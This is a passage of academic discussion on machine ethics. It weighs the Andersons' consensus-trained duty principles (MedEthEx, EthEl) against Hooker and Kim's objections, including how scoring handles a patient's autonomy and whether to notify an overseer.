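In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, the Andersons reply that they train on clear cases, where applied ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the decision. They say they would keep autonomous machines out of domains without such a consensus. Relying on consensus guards against one ethicist's peculiar views, but not against a bias that most ethicists share.

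Hooker and Kim anticipate the reply and object that a machine may have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons can answer that nobody has to deploy the machine. That answer works for a domain known to be contentious, but it helps less when a contentious case turns up in a domain that seemed safe. The evenly split questions in the Ethical Turing Test suggest that this could happen.

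The Andersons' position has since shifted a little. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Gounaris and Kosteletos's interview with the pair, Susan Leigh Anderson still holds that applied ethicists have an expertise that others lack. But she now accepts that the public should have a say in what driverless cars do when someone may die. She had opposed autonomous machines in life-and-death domains, and changed her mind about cars because she expects them to cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

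Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from requirements of rational consistency. One requirement is that people must be able to act on their reasons even if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because it is easy fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. Another is that an action must not interfere with other people's ethical action plans. Humans would still have to supply the facts, state the reasons for each action and judge what it is rational to believe, so some of the disagreement would move to those tasks.

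They also object to how the Andersons score autonomy. They argue that if violating one person's autonomy benefited 10,000 others, the system would need a score of −10,001 to prevent it. This would be a problem for a weighted sum, but clauses don't add duties together. A clause that allows no loss on autonomy rules out the action however large the benefit.

Hooker and Kim's other example is harder to answer. A patient refuses medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a system must decide whether to notify an overseer. To illustrate the Andersons' view, Hooker and Kim score notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2). The differentials are then (0, −2, 4), and not notifying is the preferred action. They reply that notifying doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop her from doing anything she plans to do. Notifying might violate her autonomy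 if it led to a loss of privileges, unless she had given informed consent.

If autonomy scores 0 for both actions, the positive case becomes (0, −2, 0). The preferred action is no longer better on any duty, so no principle can reproduce the verdict. MedEthEx's published clauses, which EthEl also uses to decide when to notify an overseer, return a tie for these scores, even though notifying is better on one duty and worse on none.
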